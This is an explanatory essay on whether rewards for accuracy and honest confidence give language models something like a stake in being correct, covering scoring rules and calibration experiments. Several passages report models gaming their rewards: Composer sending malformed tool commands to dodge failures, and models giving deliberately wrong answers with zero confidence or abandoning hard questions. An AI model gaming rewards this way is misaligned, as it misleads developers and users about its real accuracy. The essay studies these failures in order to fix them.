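# Can training give a model something functionally like a stake in being correct?

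## What it would mean for a model to have a stake in being correct

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to text. Developers shape its behaviour partly with rewards, numbers that a training algorithm uses to make some outputs more likely and others less. They can reward accurate answers and honest confidence, and penalise confident errors. A person treated this way would have a stake in being correct, because she would lose something by being wrong, and that prospect would tend to make her careful. It is less clear whether the training gives a model a *functional stake*, meaning a disposition that affects its behaviour as a person's stake would, whether or not the model feels anything.

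In a Minnesota lawsuit, a person and a model made the same mistake. Jeff Hancock, a professor of communication at Stanford, wrote an expert declaration for the state's attorney general, who was defending a law against political deepfakes. He drafted it with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which apparently supplied citations to two academic articles that do not exist and the wrong authors for a third. Hancock signed the declaration under penalty of perjury without checking the citations. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted that he had not meant to deceive anyone, but it excluded his testimony, refused to admit a corrected version, and wrote that the citations had destroyed his credibility with the court.

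Nothing comparable happened to GPT-4o. The order imposes no penalty on it, and the exchange with Hancock did not change its parameters, the numbers that determine what it outputs, so the next user who asked for references got the same model. But errors of this kind had presumably counted against it during training.

### How a model learns, and where the reward goes

Training starts with *pretraining*. An algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text and has it assign a probability to every possible next word. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next word more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text fluently.

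It will also produce *hallucinations*, plausible falsehoods that it states with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. They explain such errors statistically. A model can learn spelling because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so a date that appears only once in the training text gives the model very little to learn from. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, a model should hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthday questions after pretraining, even if every sentence in the text is true.

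A model's *confidence* is the probability it states or implies that its answer is right. *Calibration* is agreement between confidence and accuracy, so about 70% of the answers a calibrated model gives with 70% confidence are right. A calibrated model may still know very little. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be wet. Calibration also doesn't prevent hallucination. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) points out that pretrained models are often fairly well calibrated in their word probabilities. A model may spread its probability sensibly over many possible birthdays, but it then has to pick one, and the reader sees a definite date with no sign of the model's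 uncertainty.

Later stages of training try to correct this, and much of that work uses *reinforcement learning*. The model generates answers, a scoring procedure turns each answer into a reward, and an algorithm alters the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which usually pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A common algorithm for the purpose is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples several answers to the same question and compares them with one another. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the rule for an answer's "advantage", the number that decides which way the algorithm pushes:

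advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model answers a birthday question four times, with one right date, two wrong dates and one "I don't know". The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right date gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the other answers gets about −0.58. The algorithm therefore penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as each fabricated date. If all four answers had been wrong, every advantage would have been zero and the rewards would not have changed the model.

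The example shows why plain right-or-wrong grading discourages *abstention*, or declining to answer. Public tests of models create the same pressure. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52% of the questions, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher. Developers can reverse the pressure by subtracting points for wrong answers, or by using a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score for reporting confidence honestly.

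Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that in ordinary reinforcement learning, a model doesn't receive reward the way a dog receives a biscuit for sitting. The model acts, a separate program scores what it did, and the algorithm changes the parameters, but the score never reaches the model. Ringer compares this to a breeder who asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Eventually the breeder has a dog that sits on command, even though no dog was ever given a biscuit. Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the related point that reward builds habits of computation into an agent and need not become what the agent values.

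These arguments remove the simplest reason to expect a stake, that the model wants its reward and behaves carefully to get it. They do not show that a stake is impossible, because how a disposition arose doesn't settle what it does now. Ringer allows that selection could produce a model with goals of some kind, and natural selection, which also involves no rewards, produced animals that fear injury.

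Developers usually stop adjusting a model once they release it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, call this pattern "train-then-fix" and trace it to game-playing programs such as TD-Gammon and AlphaGo, whose developers froze them before they competed. They write that most providers of language models train on static data and release a new model every few months. Their exception is Cursor, which makes a code editor. Its Tab system, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor retrains it on users' reactions about every two hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes similar training for Cursor's coding model, Composer, with a new version as often as every five hours. Even at that pace, the version that makes a bad edit stays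 the same until a successor with different parameters replaces it.

### Incentives, stakes and accountability

Talk of making a model "pay" for its errors runs together several things that come apart quite easily in human life.

An *incentive* is a payoff that depends on what one does. A quiz contestant who wins £100 for each right answer and loses nothing for a wrong one has an incentive to be right, but also to guess. Reward in training works much like an incentive because it makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, including behaviour that nobody meant to reward. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer sent a malformed command to one of its software tools. Composer therefore received no negative reward for malformed commands and, as Jackson and colleagues report, learned to send them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had to start counting these commands as failures.

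A *stake* is something one can lose. Someone who gathers wild mushrooms alone and eats them has a large stake in identifying them correctly, even though nobody pays her to get it right or will ask her to explain herself. Unlike the quiz contestant, she could lose something she already has, such as her health, if she makes a mistake.

*Accountability* needs a second party. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The mushroom gatherer has no forum. A retired official who must explain an old blunder to an inquiry has one, even if he has very little left to lose. Philosophers dispute, though, whether someone beyond the reach of sanctions can be fully accountable. Bovens's *Two Concepts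 of Accountability* also distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a quality of people who conduct themselves well, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which others can call someone to account. The mechanism is the relevant sense here, because a scrupulous speaker may still not be accountable if nobody can demand an explanation.

Hancock had a stake in being correct because he had professional standing to lose. He also had a forum in which to explain how the citations got into the declaration, and a judge read his account.

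### Five tests of a functional stake

The five tests below are a working list, not an established definition. Each looks for an effect that having a stake usually has on a careful person. We can check a model for these effects without first settling whether it can feel or lose anything.

1. Consequence: being right or wrong changes what the system later does.
2. Scale: the system takes more care when an error costs more.
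3. Carry-over: it takes care where nobody is scoring.
4. Target: it tracks correctness and not the scorer's approval.
5. Answerability: others can hold it to what it said.

When a weather forecaster predicts a dry afternoon and it rains, she goes back to her charts and reads the next similar front differently. Her mistake has a consequence in the sense that it changes her later behavior. This condition alone is easy to meet, since a spam filter meets it by adjusting whenever a user marks a message as junk. For a language model, we also have to specify which system behaves differently afterwards. A running model may have no record of its mistake except the text of the conversation, while a later version may have parameters that the mistake helped to change.

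The same forecaster should take more care over a gale warning for fishing boats than over a picnic forecast, because an error could do more harm. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota expected this sense of scale from Hancock and did not find it. He normally checked the citations in his academic articles with reference software, but he skipped that step for a document he signed under penalty of perjury. So people fail this test too, and passing it is probably a matter of degree. For models, Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented meaning for an acronym with an invented capacity limit for a lift, which could do far more harm. They observe that penalties for error have traditionally been applied only during scoring, where the model has no access to them. A model trained under one fixed penalty might become more cautious about everything without learning to take more care when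 an error would do more harm.

Carry-over means that care about being correct persists when nobody is keeping a record. A forecaster shows it if she still takes the trouble to say "probably" when a neighbour asks whether to hang out the washing. Bovens (2005) allows that the forum to which a person answers may be his own conscience, which is one account of how people come to behave like this. Kalai and colleagues suggest another, that people learn the value of admitting doubt from hard experience outside school, whereas the usual evaluations keep language models permanently in exam conditions. Carry-over is a particular problem for RLVR because the method needs questions with checkable answers, and much of what users ask has none.

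An expert witness who depends on one law firm for his income has a motive to please the firm's lawyers, and giving them correct opinions is only one way to do that. As long as the correct opinion is also the welcome one, we can't tell from his record whether he is trying to be correct or to please. To find out, we need a case where the correct opinion is unwelcome. Ringer describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test on a game-playing agent. In training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. "Go to the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, between output that improves on the surface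 and output that tracks the truth better.

Answerability involves other people. When the plaintiffs challenged the citations, the attorney general's office could contact Hancock, he could explain how they got there, and the court could weigh his explanation. This assumes that the person being questioned made the statement and can give his reasons for it. When a model gives three different birthdays in three attempts, it is not obvious which one anyone could hold it to. Reynolds uses "answerable" more broadly, for any arrangement in which a discrepancy can affect what it produces, accepts or withdraws. A database with good error-checking might qualify. The fifth test requires somebody who can demand an explanation, and it matters whether the explanation has to come from the model or from a person who relied on it. The Minnesota court expected it from the people, and reminded the attorney general's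 lawyers that checking the truth of what they file is a "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

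## Scoring rules: why an honest report earns the best expected score

A *scoring rule* is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is known. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wrote that forecasters who know how they are graded can commonly "hedge", meaning they report something other than what they expect to get a better grade. They can do this because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the grade than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to report anything except what they expected.

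Some natural scoring rules don't give an honest report the best expected score. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain, and her employer penalizes her by the gap between her stated probability and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If she says 70%, she loses 0.3 when it rains and 0.7 when it stays dry, which averages 0.42. If she says 100%, she loses nothing when it rains and 1 when it stays dry, which averages 0.30, so she does better by overstating her confidence.

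### The Brier score

Brier's remedy was to square the gap. In the version most people now use for yes-or-no events, the *Brier score* is

(q − x)²

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event has probability p, the score is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² with probability 1 − p, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

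The term p(1 − p) doesn't contain q, so the forecaster's report doesn't affect it. The term (q − p)² is zero when she reports exactly p and positive otherwise, so reporting p gives her the lowest expected penalty. With a 70% chance of rain, her expected penalty is 0.21 if she reports 70%, 0.25 if she reports 90% and 0.30 if she reports 100%.

Brier's own example, ten forecasts for occasions on which it rained three times, fits the formula. The scores given here are half of Brier's, because he added together the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the modern score. A forecaster who can't tell which days are more likely to be wet does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.21, or 0.3 × 0.7. Saying 20% every time scores 0.22, and the extra 0.01 is (0.2 − 0.3)². The actual forecasts scored better, at about 0.095, because they generally gave rain a higher probability on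 the days when it rained. The Brier score therefore rewards a forecaster for telling wet days from dry ones, which calibration alone doesn't measure.

This reasoning also applies to a language model, even though its answer to a factual question is already right or wrong when it appears. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about an answer whose correctness is fixed. For a model, then, p is roughly the share of right answers among those it can't tell apart with the information it has.

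### How much an exaggeration costs

Squaring the gap means that small exaggerations barely worsen the expected score. A forecaster who says 75% when she should say 70% worsens her expected score from 0.21 to 0.2125. Halving an exaggeration cuts this difference to a quarter, so the incentive to correct it fades as the report gets close to the honest one.

Chance can easily hide a difference of this size. Suppose we compare reports of 70% and 90% on a series of questions that each have a 70% chance of a "yes". The honest report does better by an average of 0.04 per question, but it takes about 84 questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling a real difference from luck. For reports of 70% and 75%, it takes about 1,340 questions. *Probabilistic Forecasts and Reproducing Scoring Systems*, a memorandum from the American research institute RAND, warned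 that scoring systems that reward honesty may need many forecasts to tell accurate forecasters from inaccurate ones. A model in training gets many thousands of questions, but by the same arithmetic, the Brier score will probably correct extreme overconfidence much sooner than it removes errors of a few percentage points.

The *logarithmic score* penalizes confident errors more heavily than the Brier score. The forecaster loses −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a 70% chance of rain, she loses 0.61 on average by saying 70% and 0.76 by saying 90%. If she says 100% and it stays dry, her loss is infinite. A forecaster who is wrong at 99% confidence loses 4.6, and at 99.9% she loses 6.9, whereas the Brier score for either error is just under 1.

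This rule goes back at least to Good's *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992). Pretraining applies a version of it to language models before any reinforcement learning begins, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual text. Kalai and colleagues use this to explain why pretrained models tend towards calibration.

### Proper scoring rules in general

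A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the honest one, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) traces the term *proper* to Winkler and Murphy in 1968. McCarthy had described the general form of such rules in 1956 for events with a finite number of outcomes, and Gneiting and Raftery extended his result to almost any kind of forecast. Savage used the rules in 1971 to study how to draw out people's subjective probabilities. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), the rules became a principled way of assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology in the 1970s.

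Their result can be shown on a graph for yes-or-no events. With scores defined so that higher is better, a curve shows an honest forecaster's expected score for each true probability p. For the Brier score the curve is −p(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 1/2, where the outcome is hardest to predict. Reporting q fixes one score for "yes" and another for "no". As p varies, the average of those two scores traces a straight line that touches the curve at q. The forecaster's expected score is the height of that line at the true p. Because the curve bends upwards, the line lies below it everywhere except at q, so she lowers her expected score by reporting anything but p. Any curve that bends upwards like this gives a strictly proper rule, and every strictly proper rule comes from such a curve.

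Gneiting and Raftery show that right-or-wrong grading, which gives a score of 1 when the outcome the forecaster called most likely occurs and 0 otherwise, is proper but not strictly proper. A forecaster who expects rain gets the same score whether she says 51% or 99%, so she has no incentive either to exaggerate her confidence or to report it honestly.

### Why right-or-wrong grading makes guessing the best policy

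When a model may decline to answer, grading that awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else gives it a clear incentive to answer anyway. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under this grading, whatever the model believes.

Suppose a question has a finite number of possible answers and at least one of them is right. The model's probabilities for the answers must then add up to at least 1, so at least one answer has a probability above 0. The expected score for giving that answer is its probability, while "I don't know" always scores 0. If the model knows nothing about someone's birthday, a random date is right about once in 365 attempts, so guessing has an expected score of about 0.003, slightly more than abstaining. Guessing is also a *dominant* strategy, since it never scores less than abstaining and sometimes scores more.

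Most public tests grade this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only WildBench, which uses models to grade replies to real users, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. But under WildBench's ten-point guide, "I don't know" may still score lower (3 or 4, for failing to help the user) than a fair reply that contains hallucinations (5 or 6).

### What a penalty for wrong answers changes

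Exam boards have long had a remedy, which is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ, where λ is the *error penalty*. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − λ(1 − p)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points and abstaining earns 0. If a model's answer has probability p of being correct, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than λ/(1 + λ), so to maximize its expected score, the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. With no penalty the threshold is 0, and the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Under a penalty of 3, answering at 60% confidence earns 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% it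 earns 0.2 on average, so the model should answer.

Kalai and colleagues point out that penalizing errors is strategically equivalent to rewarding abstention. Instead of deducting 3 points for an error, an examiner can deduct nothing and give 75% credit for "I don't know". Subtracting 0.75 from each score under the second scheme and dividing by 0.25 gives the score under the first, so the confidence threshold for answering stays the same.

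The equivalence matters for whether a penalty can give a model something to lose. GRPO computes exactly the same advantages on both scales, although a person may well feel a difference between losing three points and missing out on partial credit. The penalty's minus sign therefore has no effect of its own on the model. Training depends only on how the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions compare with one another.

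Training with a single penalty also has a limit, which Damani and colleagues observe: the model learns only whether its confidence is above the threshold. Under a penalty of 3, the model does best to answer whether it is 76% or 99% confident, so the reader can't tell the two cases apart.

### Paying for right answers and honest confidence together

Asking the model to state its confidence avoids this limit but creates a new problem. Unlike a weather forecaster, a model chooses the event its confidence is about, because it chooses its own answer. Under the Brier score alone, an honest model loses 0.25 on average for an answer with an even chance of being right. If it gives an answer it knows to be false and states 0% confidence, it loses nothing. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about calibration error, which is zero for a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence.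 If training rewarded only honest confidence, a deliberately false answer would score best on any question the model couldn't answer with certainty. Damani and colleagues report that training on the Brier score alone did produce this behavior.

They propose adding a reward of 1 for a right answer:

reward = x − (q − x)²

Here x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)², a wrong one earns −q², and the expected reward works out as

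p² − (q − p)²

For any given answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which earns an expected score of p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An honest even-chance answer now earns 0.25 on average, and a deliberate error still earns 0. The formula therefore rewards both accuracy and honesty without a trade-off between them.

The logarithmic score doesn't combine as well with a reward for correctness. With the same reward of 1 for a right answer, an honest report earns p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) on average. At p = 0.5 that is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, whereas a deliberately false answer given with zero confidence earns 0. The table gives the average reward for an honest report under four schemes.

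| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Correctness + Brier | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberate error) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, calculate when a deliberate error earns a higher expected score than an honest attempt. With the logarithmic score, this happens when the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. With a double-weighted Brier score, the threshold is 50%. The model would then have an incentive to give up on its hardest questions while still answering the easy ones, so a developer who looked only at easy questions might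 miss the problem.

Damani and colleagues also work out which rules are safe. Let b be the reward for a right answer. Let S(p,1) be the loss under the scoring rule when the model states confidence p and is right, and S(p,0) the loss when it is wrong. An honest report earns on average

W(p) = bp − pS(p,1) − (1 − p)S(p,0)

Better answers pay at least as much as worse ones if W never falls as p rises. A small rise in p makes a right answer more likely and also moves the honest report. Moving the report has almost no effect on the reward, because the honest report was already the best one. The slope of W is therefore b − S(p,1) + S(p,0), which gives the condition

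S(p,1) − S(p,0) ≤ b for every p

The left-hand side is how much larger the scoring rule's penalty is when the answer is right than when it is wrong, at a stated confidence p. It can be positive because 5% confidence in an answer that turns out to be right is a poor forecast. The reward for correctness has to be large enough to offset this difference. For the Brier score, the difference is (1 − p)² − p², or 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a reward of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which is about 4.6 at a confidence of 1% and grows without limit as the confidence approaches zero, so no finite reward is enough at every confidence.

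A developer can still use the logarithmic score by ruling out extreme confidences. Tan and colleagues divide the logarithmic loss by ln 202, about 5.3. The loss for a correct answer then stays at or below 1 as long as the model can't state a confidence lower than 1 in 203.

### One confidence, many penalties

Tan and colleagues, building on work by Wu and colleagues, prove that these combined rewards are closely related to the error penalty. Imagine that a model faces the same question in many quizzes, each with its own penalty and so its own threshold t for answering. If the model states a confidence q of 60%, it answers in every quiz with a threshold below 60% and sits out the rest. If lenient quizzes are more common than strict ones, in proportion to 1 − t, the model's average score is 1 − (1 − q)² when it is right and −q² when it is wrong, which is the reward that Damani and colleagues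 use. Gneiting and Raftery recount that Schervish connected scoring rules with the losses from wrong decisions in a similar way in 1989.

A different mix of quizzes gives a different rule. If every threshold is equally common, a right answer given with confidence q earns q and a wrong one earns q + ln(1 − q). An honest report still earns the best expected score, but overstating confidence now loses more than understating it by the same amount. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, claiming 90% lowers the expected score by about 0.13 and claiming 50% lowers it by about 0.05, whereas with the Brier score either lowers it by 0.04. A developer can therefore penalize overconfidence more than excessive caution without giving the model a reason to understate its confidence.

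A stated confidence is also more flexible than a single fixed penalty, because the user can decide how much confidence is enough. But then the user is the one adjusting for how serious an error would be. The model has no reason to adjust unless the developer varies the penalty and states it in the model's instructions, as Kalai and colleagues propose for tests.

### What the theorems assume

All these results concern a reporter that maximises its expected score. Training pushes a model in that direction, but it uses a limited number of samples and may stop well short of the maximum. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, it also gives some questions more weight than others, so it doesn't maximise the plain average reward. Damani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both left out that division when they trained models on confidence.

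The reporter must also be neutral to risk, as Carvalho (2015) points out in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*. Suppose a forecaster receives £100 minus £100 times her Brier score, and values money by its square root, so that £100 is worth only twice as much to her as £25. If she believes the chance of rain is 70%, her best report is about 65%, because moving towards 50% raises the lower of her two possible payments. A strictly proper rule can therefore still lead someone who understands it perfectly to report dishonestly, and recovering her real belief requires knowing her attitude to risk.

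Brier's forecasters could not affect whether it rained, but some forecasters can influence the events they predict. A central banker who predicts a run on a bank may help to cause one. A forecaster with such influence can improve her score by changing the event instead of her forecast. She may also care about things other than her score. RAND's memorandum warned that in political, economic and military forecasting, even a scoring system with no built-in reason to distort forecasts may be "polluted by conflict of interest".

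Finally, the scorer has to be right about what happened. Rain gauges are fairly reliable, but many tests of language models use another model as the judge, and Kalai and colleagues note that these judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct. A model then earns the best expected score by reporting the probability that the judge will accept its answer. If the judge accepts 80% of answers of a certain kind and only 60% of them are true, a strictly proper rule favors a stated confidence of 80%.

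Even when every assumption holds, the theorems only identify the report with the best expected score. If a printed table of past rainfall and a forecaster worried about the harvest both give a 30% chance of rain, they get the same Brier score.

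## Experiments that reward accurate confidence

A scoring rule determines which report has the best expected score, but only an experiment can show whether training leads a model to give that report. Researchers were studying models' confidence before this kind of training began. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether an answer was true or false, and treated the probability of "true" as the model's confidence. In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to state its confidence in words, using its measured accuracy as the target. Damani and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning often worsens calibration.

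Since then, researchers have moved from measuring models' confidence to rewarding models when their confidence is accurate. In 2024 and 2025, two groups used proper scoring rules as rewards. One used the Brier score and the other used a capped logarithmic score. Both rewarded only the accuracy of the stated confidence, so a model could still get the best score by giving a wrong answer on purpose and reporting very low confidence in it. Damani and colleagues also rewarded correct answers.

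### The RLCR experiment

Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), uses the combined correctness and Brier reward from the previous section. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an openly available model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two paragraphs. The model saw eight paragraphs with every question. Damani and colleagues left both relevant paragraphs in for a third of the questions, removed one for another third, and removed both for the rest, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. It made 32 attempts at each question, each with some reasoning, an answer, a passage on what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

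The main comparison is with the same model after ordinary RLVR. Damani and colleagues asked that model for its confidence afterwards. To try to get better confidence estimates, they also trained a second seven-billion-parameter model to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right, and fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the same thing from the model's internal activity.

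They measured *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An ECE of 0 is perfect. The last two columns give averages over six question sets not used in training.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | Unfamiliar sets: ECE |
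|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLVR + linear probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 53.9% | 0.38 |
| RLVR + second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The RLVR model has this ECE because it put almost all its confidences between 90% and 100%. A model that always claimed 100% confidence and was right 63% of the time would have an ECE of exactly 0.37. RLCR spread the confidences over the whole range and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

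A model that gave every answer 62% confidence would also have an ECE near 0, but its Brier score would be about 0.235. RLCR scored 0.21, so its confidence carries some information about individual answers. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, RLCR gives the right one more confidence about 69% of the time, whereas RLVR does no better than chance.

Damani and colleagues also tested whether the better calibration came from the reward or just from the instruction to write about uncertainty. Giving the RLVR model the same instruction only lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the written analysis from the RLCR model raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

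The results on mathematics were less one-sided. After training on 15,000 problems with numerical answers, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10 on three maths tests, against 0.26 for RLVR, at nearly the same accuracy. But the second model also reached 0.10, and it was better than RLCR at ranking right answers above wrong ones. When the HotpotQA experiment was repeated with other models, RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, against 0.38 for RLVR, and 0.23 with Qwen3-8B, against 0.36 for RLVR.

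### How much carries over to unfamiliar questions

The six unfamiliar datasets test whether what the model learned carries over, because it had never earned a reward on them. They cover trivia, obscure facts, common sense, school and competition mathematics, and graduate-level science. RLVR left the model worse calibrated on them than it was before reinforcement learning, while RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error. Something the model learned on HotpotQA therefore affected how it reported its confidence on other datasets.

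An ECE of 0.21 is still large, since it means that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it got 91% right and had an ECE of 0.30. Because these accuracies are so extreme, most of the error must be overconfidence on SimpleQA and underconfidence on CommonsenseQA. If all of it was, the model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of only about 15 points, while its accuracy differed by 79. The RLVR model was better calibrated on CommonsenseQA, with an ECE of 0.09, but only because it is always very confident and the questions were easy.

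The training questions also seem to affect what carries over to unfamiliar ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives a baseline Brier score of 0.25, which an unskilled forecaster gets by saying 50% every time. On unfamiliar questions, the model that Damani and colleagues trained on HotpotQA beat this with 0.21, but the one they trained on mathematics did worse, at 0.28. One possible reason is that many of the HotpotQA training questions gave the model too little information to answer them.

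Unwanted habits can carry over too. Before the maths training, Damani and colleagues had one version of the model imitate uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. This version was the best calibrated of the maths-trained models, but its accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell to 43.8%. It often found the right answer in its reasoning but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

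In these tests, the RLCR model got the same instructions as in training, including the request to state its confidence. The results therefore show that the effect of training carries over to new subjects, but they don't show whether the model would express uncertainty in an ordinary conversation without being asked.

### Which rewards worked

Tan and colleagues compared 13 rewards on small models. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained separately on each set of questions.

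| Reward | BigMath accuracy | BigMath ECE | DeepMath accuracy (hard questions) | HotpotQA-Modified accuracy (hard questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 67.4% | 0.317 | 41.9% | 21.0% |
| Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.005 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 66.8% | 0.024 | 39.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 67.1% | 0.039 | 0.0% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + logarithmic | 63.4% | 0.083 | 0.0% | 2.0% |

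The best-calibrated model in the table gets almost nothing right. Of these rewards, only the combination of correctness and the Brier score improved calibration without a large loss of accuracy on any set.

In theory, the last two rewards both favor giving up on hard questions, and on HotpotQA-Modified the model did give up more often on harder ones. With the double-weighted Brier score, its accuracy was about 16% lower on easy questions, 45% lower on medium ones and 54% lower on hard ones than with training on correctness alone. In one example that Tan and colleagues print from the end of training, six of eight attempts at a question gave a reply such as "Unknown" with zero confidence, while the other two gave a real answer with 60% or 70% confidence.

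But the flawed rewards didn't always do harm. On BigMath, the double-weighted Brier score gave almost the same accuracy and calibration as the sound version. The model kept answering the hard BigMath problems even though it got only about 32% of them right, and giving up earns more reward when accuracy is below 50%. A somewhat larger model, Qwen3-4B, didn't give up on DeepMath under either flawed reward. Damani and colleagues found something similar with the logarithmic score. In a small guessing game, the model trained on it learned to abstain almost every time, but on HotpotQA the same score produced 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, only slightly worse than the Brier version.

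A likely explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears among the model's attempts. If a model rarely answers a maths problem with "Unknown" and zero confidence, the algorithm has few chances to reward that answer. So the policy that would score best in theory is a poor guide to what a particular training run will produce.

Tan and colleagues also varied how heavily the reward penalised overconfidence relative to excessive caution, and the models' errors shifted roughly as the theory predicts. On BigMath, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 32 percentage points with a reward for correctness alone, 18 with a reward that penalised overconfidence only lightly, 2 with the ordinary Brier combination and less than 1 with a rule that was harsher on overconfidence. On DeepMath, however, accuracy on hard questions fell to 29% under the harsher rule. Tan and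 colleagues suggest that this rule favours low-confidence attempts early in training, and since these are more often wrong, the model has fewer right answers to learn from.

### RL-ARC: a better result from an imperfect rule

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, asked the model for two confidences, q in its answer and r in its reasoning. They added a penalty to the RLCR reward, so that a right answer earns

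1 − (1 − q)² − u(q − r)²

and a wrong answer earns

−q² − vr²

where u and v are positive weights that the developer chooses. After a right answer, the extra term penalises a gap between the two confidences. After a wrong one, it penalises confidence in the reasoning.

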